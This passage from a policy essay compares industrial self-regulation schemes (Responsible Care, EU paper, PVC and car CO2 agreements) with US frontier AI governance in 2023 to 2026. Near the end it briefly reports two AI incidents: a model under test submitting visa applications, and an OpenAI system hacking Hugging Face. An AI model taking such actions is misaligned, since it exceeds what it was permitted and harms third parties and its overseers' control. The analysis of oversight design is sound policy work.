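The draft also tested Dawson and Segerson's model, in which some firms carry out a voluntary agreement while others free-ride. If that had happened here, some group of members should have cut its pollution. But the programme's effect hardly varied with plant or firm size, and it clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants. These plants tended to have been very dirty, and they may have learned something from better-run members.

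Gamper-Rabindran and Finger can't say why a safety programme might increase pollution. Regulators may watch members less closely, or firms may treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

The same two researchers then studied accidents and got a very different result. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used records of 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 members' plants each year, a 69% reduction.

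Their instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal law already required it to cut. A firm with a high share had to reduce this pollution anyway, so it could join the programme for the publicity and meet its pollution code at little extra cost. The equipment used to cut these releases, such as an incinerator for waste gases, should have little effect on whether a tank explodes.

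A presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows that, in the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants. The large benefit appears only when one estimates how dangerous members' plants would have been without the programme.

| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, recorded | 1.59 |
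| Members' plants without the programme, from matching similar plants | about 2.25 |
| Members' plants without the programme, main estimate | 4.31 |

The main estimate therefore implies that members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants if their owners had not joined. Members did run larger and dirtier plants, but that is a big difference to infer from an instrumental variable. The second method, which pairs members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 29%. Even this reduction would have saved around $180 million a year.

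Serious accidents are also rare. The study counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and there were 304 in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year). The main result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. The study is decent evidence that the programme prevented some accidents, but it does not reliably show how many.

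Responsible Care may have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that accidents are expensive for the company that has them, because of legal liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent many of them by being more attentive. Workers have an obvious reason to help. Reducing toxic releases, by contrast, often means rebuilding part of the plant, and since the law left several of the chemicals unregulated, a company might get nothing back for the expense. In 1982, Braithwaite had expected much the same of voluntary programmes.

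The accident result is weak evidence that self-regulation can work without government, because members' plants and other plants were both subject to federal safety inspections, penalties and lawsuits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation, since the law largely determines which of a programme's goals are worthwhile for a company to pursue.

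### Outside certification

In 2002, the Duke Chronicle reported, a spokesman for the association responded to the critical research by saying the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Certification of the whole programme became mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compares members' emissions before and after that date with those of plants outside the programme.

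Under the old rules, a chief executive could sign a flattering self-assessment and nobody would contradict it. The new rules required an outside auditor to confirm that the company followed the programme's management standard. Certification should discourage firms that want to join only to deflect scrutiny, and it gives the association evidence it could use to discipline a member.

Certification does less about the codes' other weakness, which is that they required procedures instead of results. A plant can have well-kept records, trained staff and a certified management system, and still release as much of a legal pollutant as before. The new management system and the security programme also began at about the same time, so it is hard to attribute any later change to certification alone.

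The findings against Responsible Care apply to the programme before these reforms, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to schemes without independent certification. Andrew King later wrote that his research with Lenox had helped to reform the programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes need, first, outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation and, second, impartial checking.

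### Promises to the regulator

Members of Responsible Care made their promises to the public and to each other, whereas companies that use the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy deal directly with the regulator. If a company finds its own violations, reports them promptly and corrects them, the EPA waives some or all of the punitive part of the fine. The agency hopes that such companies will go on policing themselves, but a company might also report one small violation to look cooperative and then do nothing more.

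Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when these commitments led to better compliance at industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They measured regular government inspection separately from explicit threats of punishment, a distinction most arguments about the government's role don't make.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a bad record were also less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst at the facilities where the regulator most needed improvement.

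Short and Toffel explain the result by managers' motives. Some managers promise to police themselves because they think they should, and inspections support them by showing that the regulator takes the rules seriously and that competitors are not getting away with violations. A manager who promises mainly to make a threat go away has little reason to continue once it is gone. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin at the base of the enforcement pyramid.

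A less flattering explanation is that threats change who makes the promise. Suppose a regulator leaves 100 facilities alone, and 20 of them volunteer to police themselves and 15 do. It sends a threatening letter to another 100, and 60 of them promise to police themselves and 25 do. Only 42% of those who promised under threat kept their word, compared with 75% of the volunteers, but the letters still produced ten more facilities that police themselves, so a lower rate of follow-through doesn't show that a threat did no good. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same pair, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after recent enforcement against them, so pressure does seem to bring in more promises.

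The study's other weakness is that regulators don't choose whom to inspect or threaten at random. If they tend to threaten facilities they already distrust for reasons that don't appear in the data, those facilities would have broken more promises even without the threats.

Even with these doubts, the result is a problem for the simple claim that self-regulation works when government threatens. A facility that inspectors visit often is still under a kind of threat, because it knows they may catch it breaking a promise and can legally punish it. A constant chance of detection seems to be what helps, and a specific ultimatum is a doubtful substitute. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

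The distinction is useful for judging industry bodies, because companies often set them up to stop a particular bill or rule. Such a body resembles the promise made under threat, so we would expect its members to lose interest once the bill or rule is dropped. INPO was founded partly for this reason and kept its members' attention, but the NRC kept inspecting all of their plants.

### An industry of a handful of firms

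None of these methods would work well on an industry with five companies, such as frontier AI. In the draft of the pollution study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all firms in concentrated industries tend to adopt a programme at the same time, so researchers have no outsiders for comparison. Serious accidents would also be too rare for a statistical study. If five companies had ten sites each, and accidents were as common as in the chemical study, it would take more than 470 years to reach that study's 304 accidents, which still left a good deal of doubt about its findings.

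The reasons for Responsible Care's failures don't all apply equally to a small industry. Free riding should be less of a problem when there are few companies. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care so much about the common benefit that they will pay more than their share of its cost. Du Pont was in roughly this position among chemical companies, but the industry had well over a thousand other firms. In an industry of five companies, each can also see fairly easily which others have joined.

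If all five companies join, adverse selection, in which the worst companies join for cover, is also no longer a problem, but they may agree on rules that the worst of them already meets. In an industry of five, one company's refusal could matter a great deal, which gives it bargaining power that no ordinary chemical firm had.

Moral hazard can arise whether a company has four competitors or 1,500, because the company can adopt a code on paper and ignore it as long as nobody outside can see what it does. King and Lenox could catch chemical companies doing this only because federal law made every plant publish its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Where no such law exists, a few firms may know a lot about each other's conduct while the government and the public know very little.

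The contrast between accidents and pollution probably carries over best, because it depends on who bears the losses. A small group of companies has good reason to cooperate to prevent failures that would lose them money or customers, such as the theft of their secrets. It has much less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people and brings no lawsuit or fine, however small the group is.

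## European industry agreements made under threat of legislation

Short and Toffel studied promises that individual factories made to a regulator. In Europe, whole industries have made similar promises to avoid new legislation. The European Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, must normally both approve them. The Commission therefore usually can't carry out a threat to legislate without their agreement.

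### Paper and PVC

In a 2008 article, Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert compared two voluntary agreements, one on recycling paper and one on PVC, a plastic used in pipes, window frames and cables. They asked separately why an industry starts to regulate itself and how well it then performs. They expected the prospect of new or stricter law to prompt self-regulation, and more rigorous government control to improve its performance.

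Environmental campaigners wanted PVC phased out, and in the late 1990s the European Commission was preparing a Green Paper (a consultation document that often leads to legislation) on it. In March 2000, four months before the Green Paper came out, the PVC industry signed a ten-year Voluntary Commitment. It promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year by 2010, to halve its use of lead stabilisers (additives that protect the plastic from heat and light) and to stop using cadmium ones. The paper industry, facing the prospect of binding rules on recycling, declared in November 2000 that it would raise Europe's paper recycling rate to 56% by 2005.

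Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation had prompted both the paper and PVC agreements. Once the agreements had prevented legislation, the threat was weak in both industries, so it could not explain why the paper industry then performed better than the PVC industry. They attributed the difference to market incentives. Paper mills buy used paper as a raw material, while PVC recyclers have to recover old pipes and window frames from building sites and sort them, which is often not worth the expense.

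The paper industry's success depends partly on how recycling is measured. Héritier and Eckert counted the 2005 target as met, but CORDIS's *Industry launches ambitious paper recycling target for Europe* gives that year's rate as 55.4%, just short of the target. EPRC's *Monitoring Report 2020*, from the industry's own recycling council, gives 61.8% for the same year. The higher figure includes used paper that Europe sold abroad for recycling, whereas the formula agreed in 2000 counted only what European mills used.

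In 2006 the industry set a new target of 66% by 2010, and the rate reached 68.5% with exports included. Under the 2000 formula, the rate was still below that target in 2020, at 65.4%. Counting exports is reasonable because the paper does get recycled, but an industry that sets its own target can also choose how to measure it.

The recycling rate was also rising before the first declaration. Figures in EPRC's *Monitoring Report* for 2024 imply that it rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year from 1991 to 2000, 2 points a year during the first declaration, and 1.3 again from 2005 to 2010. The first declaration may have sped up the rise, although growing demand from abroad would have had the same effect. Most of the rise from 1991 to 2010 would probably have happened without any declaration, which fits Héritier and Eckert's view that the market caused much of the increase.

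PVC is a harder case for them. Their data stop in 2006, when PVC recycling was still far below its target. Vinyl 2010, the body that ran the programme, reported in its *Progress Report 2011* (2011) that the industry recycled 260,842 tonnes in 2010, about 220,000 more than in 1999. The industry had also cut lead stabilisers by 76% in the fifteen countries that the agreement first covered. VinylPlus, the successor programme, reported 771,313 tonnes recycled in 2019. The industry thus kept its main promises without a strong threat of law and with less help from the market than paper had.

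One likely reason is that outsiders could check the promises. Unlike Responsible Care's pollution code, the PVC agreement gave quantities and dates. The accounting firm KPMG audited the tonnages, and a monitoring committee included people from the Commission, the Parliament, trade unions and consumer groups. The target was also fairly modest. The amount recycled in 2010 was less than 5% of the 5.4 million tonnes of PVC resin that Europe used that year. That comparison makes the task look easier than it was, because pipes and windows last for decades before they become waste.

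The industry's structure also helped, because thirteen companies made almost all of Europe's PVC resin and could organise fairly easily. The roughly 21,000 firms that turned resin into products were harder to organise. At the end of 2007 the industry created a foundation to collect money from them for recycling, and it published the names of those that paid. In 2010 it raised €780,000, an average of about €37 per firm, when the whole programme cost €6.64 million. Some of these firms paid for recycling in other ways, but the low contributions look like the partial free riding in Dawson and Segerson's model.

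Agreements like these are unusual, so one should be careful about generalising from them. The EU officially encouraged self-regulation from 2002, and in 2008 the Commission considered it in 34% of its impact assessments, the studies it carries out before proposing a law. But Verbruggen (2017) concludes in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation* that the EU rarely adopted it, partly because its institutions did not trust industries to regulate themselves. The few agreements that officials accepted in place of a law were probably more promising than most.

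### The container that nobody adopted

In intermodal transport, the threat of legislation came after the industry had begun to regulate itself, and its effort then collapsed. Meyer draws on 18 interviews, mostly with people involved, to explain why.

European goods travel on wooden pallets that fit badly into the standard international shipping container. Road hauliers, railways and shipping companies had therefore developed their own containers. Many were incompatible, so moving goods from a lorry to a train or barge often meant repacking them in another container.

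In the mid-1990s, companies that combined road and rail transport began to design a common container in a technical committee of CEN, a European standards body. A common size would save them money when they moved containers between lorries and trains, and they began the work without any threat of legislation. In May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on a long and a short version. The new design could hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25. Cranes could lift it from the top and stack it, as ships and barges require.

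In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Companies would remain free to use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further legislation if they did not adopt this one, and avoided questions about what that legislation would be. There were rumours of tax breaks for companies that used the new container, subsidies limited to those companies, and an eventual ban on all other types. The industry took the threat seriously because the Commission had broad powers over transport and its transport department was known for imposing rules.

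Until then, hauliers, barge operators and coastal shipping companies had mostly stayed out of the committee. Taking part was expensive, and they could ignore a voluntary standard. Now that they might have to use the container, they joined the committee or lobbied against the proposal. Barge operators complained that many of their boats would fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the Parliament to make the container narrower so that it would fit their ships, but then it could no longer carry the pallets it was designed for.

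The Council dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. CEN never called a vote because the standard no longer had a majority, and the companies that had worked on it lost interest. The Commission had come to prefer letting each kind of transport develop in its own way, and it withdrew the proposal in March 2008. It had also reinterpreted its size limits to allow 45-foot containers on European roads, which made the new design uncompetitive. Meyer (2013) notes in a later version of the study that the rules ended up looser, although the threat had been to tighten them.

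Meyer thinks the theory of the shadow of hierarchy is wrong in two ways. It assumes that companies want above all to avoid legislation, but the road-rail companies stood to gain from a law that would make their rivals use their container. It also overlooks how often self-regulation succeeds because only a few like-minded companies take part. A threat makes the outcome matter more to companies with conflicting interests, so they get involved too. If carrying out the threat requires legislation, they can also block it in the Parliament or the Council.

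This case refutes the claim that industries regulate themselves only under threat, because the committee reached its agreement before any threat was made. It is weaker evidence against the claim that threats often help. Scharpf expected such threats to work best when the imposed decision would be worse for everyone, and here it would have been good for some companies and bad for others. The threatened law would also have promoted the same container the industry was asked to adopt voluntarily. The paper industry could hope to avoid a law by recycling more, but a barge operator gained nothing by agreeing to a container that did not suit its boats, so its best option was to stop the whole project.

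The container might also have failed if the Commission had kept quiet. Six years after the preliminary agreement, the industry still had not adopted a final standard. The hauliers and shipping companies that later fought it might have gone on using their own containers. Meyer concludes only that a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation, and doesn't take the case as an argument for leaving industry alone.

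Container sizes also differ from safety in the incentives companies face. Once most companies use one size, the others usually have a commercial reason to follow, because an odd container is awkward to handle. But a company that skimps on safety saves money no matter how careful its competitors are. The committee's early success without a threat is therefore poor evidence that a safety body could succeed without one. The collapse is more relevant to safety, because a government that threatens to make one group's safety standard compulsory may turn that group's competitors against the standard.

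### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, committed its members to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of the average new car to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. According to DieselNet's *EU*, this was a 25% cut from the 1995 level of 186 grams, and the agreement set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar commitments for 2009.

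Each target applied to an association's members as a group. If a company with a tenth of the group's sales cut its own cars' emissions by 10 grams, the group's average fell by only 1 gram, so each company had a reason to free-ride.

These are the results, in grams per kilometre, from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010):

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
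|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese carmakers | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean carmakers | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

The European companies beat their interim target and then slowed down, cutting only 2.8 grams in the three years to 2006. In 2008 they missed the final target by 12 grams, after making nearly three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean companies came close to meeting theirs.

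The Commission could see the slowdown because an EU decision of 2000 had set up monitoring of new cars' emissions. By November 2006, according to IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006), the Commission had said that the commitments were not delivering what it expected and was preparing to push for a law. It announced its plans in February 2007 and published a proposal that included fines that December. The law followed in April 2009.

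The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the carmakers' voluntary collective agreement, which carried no fines, with a separate target for each manufacturer. The targets averaged 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, with a higher limit for makers of heavier cars. Until 2018, a company over its target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019, every gram cost €95. A company that sold a million cars at 5 grams over its target would have owed €235 million in 2015 and €475 million in 2019.

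Emissions fell much faster once the law was on its way. The European companies cut 14.6 grams between 2006 and 2009, about five times as much as in the previous three years. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment says carmakers were introducing fuel-saving models because of the coming law, record oil prices and new national taxes on high-emission cars. The Commission adds that the financial crisis changed what people bought. The figures can't separate these causes, but the timing suggests that a definite proposal influenced the companies more than the distant possibility of one had.

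The carmakers still gained considerable time. The EU had wanted an average of 120 grams since the mid-1990s. The law required carmakers to reach 130 grams by improving the cars themselves and left the remaining 10 grams to other measures. It applied to 65% of each company's new cars in 2012 and to all of them only in 2015, seventeen years after the original promise. No one can say how soon the EU would have passed a law without the voluntary agreement, but a company that expected this outcome had little reason to cut emissions quickly in 2003.

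Like the container proposal, this one divided the industry. Agence Europe's *Commission proposes directive to require manufacturers to comply with target* reports that German conservatives in the Parliament attacked it as industrial policy to benefit makers of small cars. This time the opponents lacked the votes to block the law.

### Why a possible law is a weaker backstop

The threat of legislation was more effective at getting industries to make promises than to keep them. It worked best when most companies disliked the likely law and could offer something cheaper in its place. Results then depended more on whether keeping the promise was profitable and whether outsiders could check. Outsiders monitored the carmakers well, but the carmakers had weak commercial reasons to keep cutting emissions, and their progress slowed until the Commission returned with a proposal. The container case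 went wrong because the companies disagreed about whether the law would hurt them, and those that expected to lose could block it.

A standing regulator, such as the NRC or the SEC, already has legal powers over an industry, so unlike the Commission in these cases, it usually needs no new vote before it acts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the Commission will propose a law if an industry breaks its promise, a 70% chance that the Parliament will then pass it, and a 70% chance that the Council will then agree. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only 39%, just below the 40% at which the safety programme in the earlier example was worth its cost.

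Delay weakens the threat further. The NRC could close Peach Bottom by issuing an order, but the car regulation took more than two years from announcement to adoption, and another six to apply in full. Even a company that is sure a law will come may prefer to wait if waiting saves it money.

A legislature also finds it hard to single out the companies that broke their promise. Japanese and Korean carmakers came within 3 grams of their target, yet the EU adopted the regulation before their deadline and applied it to them as well. A company that expects the same law whatever it does has a reason to free-ride. A regulator, by contrast, can close one plant or fine one broker and leave the others alone. It can also start with a small penalty, whereas a legislature that has threatened a law has few milder steps to take first.

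A standing regulator does not always act, as the SEC's long inattention to Nasdaq showed. The threat of a new law has one advantage, since Ayres and Braithwaite thought governments could bluff a whole industry more easily than a single firm. But such a bluff is most useful before the industry has made its promise, when officials are still paying attention and companies don't know how far the government will go.

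A legislature can also turn its threat into a standing power. Since the 2009 regulation, the Commission has had to calculate each carmaker's average emissions every year, publish the results and fine any company that misses its target, without further approval from the Parliament or the Council. Those two institutions can still change the target, so carmakers can try to avoid fines by persuading lawmakers to lower it. *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to lower the emissions cut required of new cars by 2035 from 100% to 87.5%.

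## Frontier AI in the United States: industry bodies and federal power, 2023 to 2026

European carmakers could guess roughly what law they would face if they broke their promise, but American frontier AI companies have had less information to base such a guess on. Between 2023 and 2026 the federal government twice accepted voluntary promises from these companies, once forced a company to disable a model it had released, and considered a supervised industry body without creating one.

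In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same subjects. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading companies also agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. By December 2026 there was still no federal regulation covering the subjects of the 2023 promises.

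Competition made such promises hard to keep. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic dropped its safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release.

### A model switched off

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order inviting companies to give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

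At about the same time, the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 anyway. After its release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and forced Anthropic to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Thomas thinks neither the companies nor the government believed this improvised approach was working.

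Other companies could learn little from the episode about how to avoid the same treatment. Officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models only in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they had not published it by 10 September. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, a mine manager who ignores a warning letter knows that a fine comes next, whereas an AI company that had followed the Fable 5 case knew only that officials might step in if a model alarmed them.

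### Plans for an AI version of FINRA

In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance. Google's plan proposed a body called a "FARO", with a structure copied from FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization (SRO). In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. He told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

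Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop his own version, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Bessent's regulator would report to the SEC. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Even in stock markets, which it understood, the SEC took years to notice what Nasdaq's dealers were doing.

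These proposals contained little about how the body would run day to day. Thomas, who had recommended a supervised SRO for AI in April while a student at Harvard Law School, tried to supply these details.

Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the amount of computation used in training. Only a handful of models on the market pass that threshold. The threshold is crude because a company could stop just short of it and still build something dangerous. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor designate companies that structure themselves to avoid membership, and eventually replace the threshold with a test of what a model can do. The supervisor would control the threshold because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign companies would have to obey the rules but would get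 no vote.

Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, much as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The companies would elect the industry members. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore puts great weight on the SRO's board, which the president could not dismiss.

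Requiring both groups to agree creates a risk that Thomas does not discuss. Suppose the board has five industry members and seven independents. Three industry members could block every replacement, and once three independents' terms expired, the industry would have a five-to-four majority. A statute could prevent this by keeping independents in their seats until someone replaces them.

The supervisor would have to approve each rule. Approval alone would not make the SRO write good rules, though, and Thomas expects an SRO under no pressure to write the minimum that the statute requires and then stop. The design therefore combines powers from two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't impose any consequence if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules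 itself. For AI, the sequence would be:

1. The supervisor asks for a rule on a particular subject, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and sets a deadline.
2. The SRO's technical staff draft a rule, and its board votes on it.
3. The supervisor approves the rule or sends it back.
4. If the SRO misses the deadline or its proposal is inadequate, the supervisor imposes a rule of its own. It has to give reasons, and the courts can review disputes.

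Thomas assumes that companies would rather write a rule themselves than have an agency write it. That is probably right, but the threat is credible only if companies believe the agency could write a workable rule without them. An agency with few engineers would struggle to convince them of that.

Enforcement would consist mostly of inspections of a model's training data, training and use after release. In Thomas's example, a company whose new model scores above a set level on a test of dangerous biological knowledge must submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the company releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and impose a fine. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can sue. For lesser problems, the SRO could order extra testing or closer monitoring. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests.

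Thomas thinks the SRO would have a reason to enforce its rules, because each company would want it to scrutinise the others. The Nasdaq case suggests this incentive has limits, because few of the large dealers wanted the NASD to end a practice that profited them all. A dozen AI companies might likewise agree to leave unenforced any rule that slows them all down. To address this, Thomas would let the supervisor punish an SRO that neglects enforcement, and also act against companies directly.

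Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. In the April version, each AI company would have held a board seat and paid fees. In the July version, a charge on the companies that supply computing power would pay for the SRO. The July version gives any one AI company less leverage, which matters more in a body with perhaps a dozen members than in FINRA, which has more than 3,000.

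Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary regulator the same freedom over pay and procedure, but argues that it has never done so, though it has repeatedly given SROs that freedom. Either way, the full design needs a statute, which would also have to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. Thomas suggests that, until Congress passes one, the president sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act and federal agencies require their contractors to comply with approved standards.

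### An industry body without a supervisor

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Later that month, the news site The Information reported that the body would have no government oversight (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

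They tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its rules would cover how companies test new models and report safety incidents, and how outside auditors qualify. Nobody had yet explained how it would enforce them.

The companies still described FINRA as their model, but without a law that compels companies to join or an agency like the SEC to back it, the Standards Authority would lack most of what makes FINRA work. INPO, the nuclear utilities' body, is a closer comparison, but it works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Standards Authority would have no such agency. The reported plan also came from only three companies, which did not include Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

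### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company would set up internal controls on its models, give the staff who oversee them enough authority, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. It also reports that the accord left room for later regulation by stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps" at some point.

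*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to enforce it themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and "They're really going to be policing each other."

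People make the same shared-fate argument about nuclear utilities, but shared fate was not enough to make the owner of Peach Bottom change. The accord gives companies no power over one another. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected that the American people suffer the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Responsible Care had the same problem with pollution, which mostly hurt people outside the companies.

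In October the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and began planning a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

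By then the task force had already dealt with one incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all the companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak corrections or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not explain what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

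On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

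On paper the accord resembles the first half of Braithwaite's 1982 scheme for enforced self-regulation.

| Braithwaite's scheme | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|
| The company writes its own rules | Yes, by 31 January 2027 |
| A government agency approves the rules | No |
| The company runs its own compliance group | Yes, by 31 December 2026 |
| Government inspectors audit the group | No, an auditor hired by the company |
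| The head of the group must report management's refusals to the agency | No |
| Breaking the rules is an offence | No |

Braithwaite's model depends on the missing parts. Without them, an executive can legally overrule the safety team, and the company can set standards it already meets. An outside auditor is still worth having, since Responsible Care's certification and the European PVC industry's audits improved on self-assessment. But the PVC auditors checked tonnages against a published target, whereas an auditor of an AI company will check whether its controls work, partly by standards the company is still writing.

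### Bills in Congress

In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A permanent testing centre would help, though the ability to test a model falls far short of the ability to stop it.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, had become law by 2 December.

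The president opposed the bills, and there was little agreement in Congress. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

### Few steps between a warning and a shutdown

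A state backstop needs legal power, independent information and the will to act. The federal government has some legal power over AI companies, as it showed when it made Anthropic disable Fable 5. Sorting its powers by the levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid shows where the gaps are.

| Level | What federal officials could use in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | The Joint Commitment, its deadlines and voluntary testing |
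| Warning | Messages such as the task force's in October |
| Civil penalty | No fine for breaking a safety commitment |
| Criminal penalty | General laws, for example against hacking |
| Suspension | Export controls, as with Fable 5 |
| Loss of licence | Nothing, because the companies need no licence |

The government has slightly more options in the middle than the table shows. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, so a company that advertised its safety commitments and ignored them might face a lawsuit. However, Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Commission. Thomas suggests that agencies could also write safety standards into their contracts. This would be a useful middle step because officials could apply such a condition to one company without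 shutting anything down.

Private lawsuits fill part of the gap. OpenAI faces a class action because one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Private suits cost Nasdaq's dealers more than the SEC did. But lawsuits come after the harm, and Thomas argues that AI companies will discount the risk of a catastrophe because they could never pay for it.

For the most part, then, the federal government can either persuade AI companies or improvise a shutdown, and it has few options in between. The NRC's penalties at Peach Bottom had a similar gap, but the NRC had a standing power to close reactors and decided when the plant could restart. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI ended within about two months, after private bargaining.

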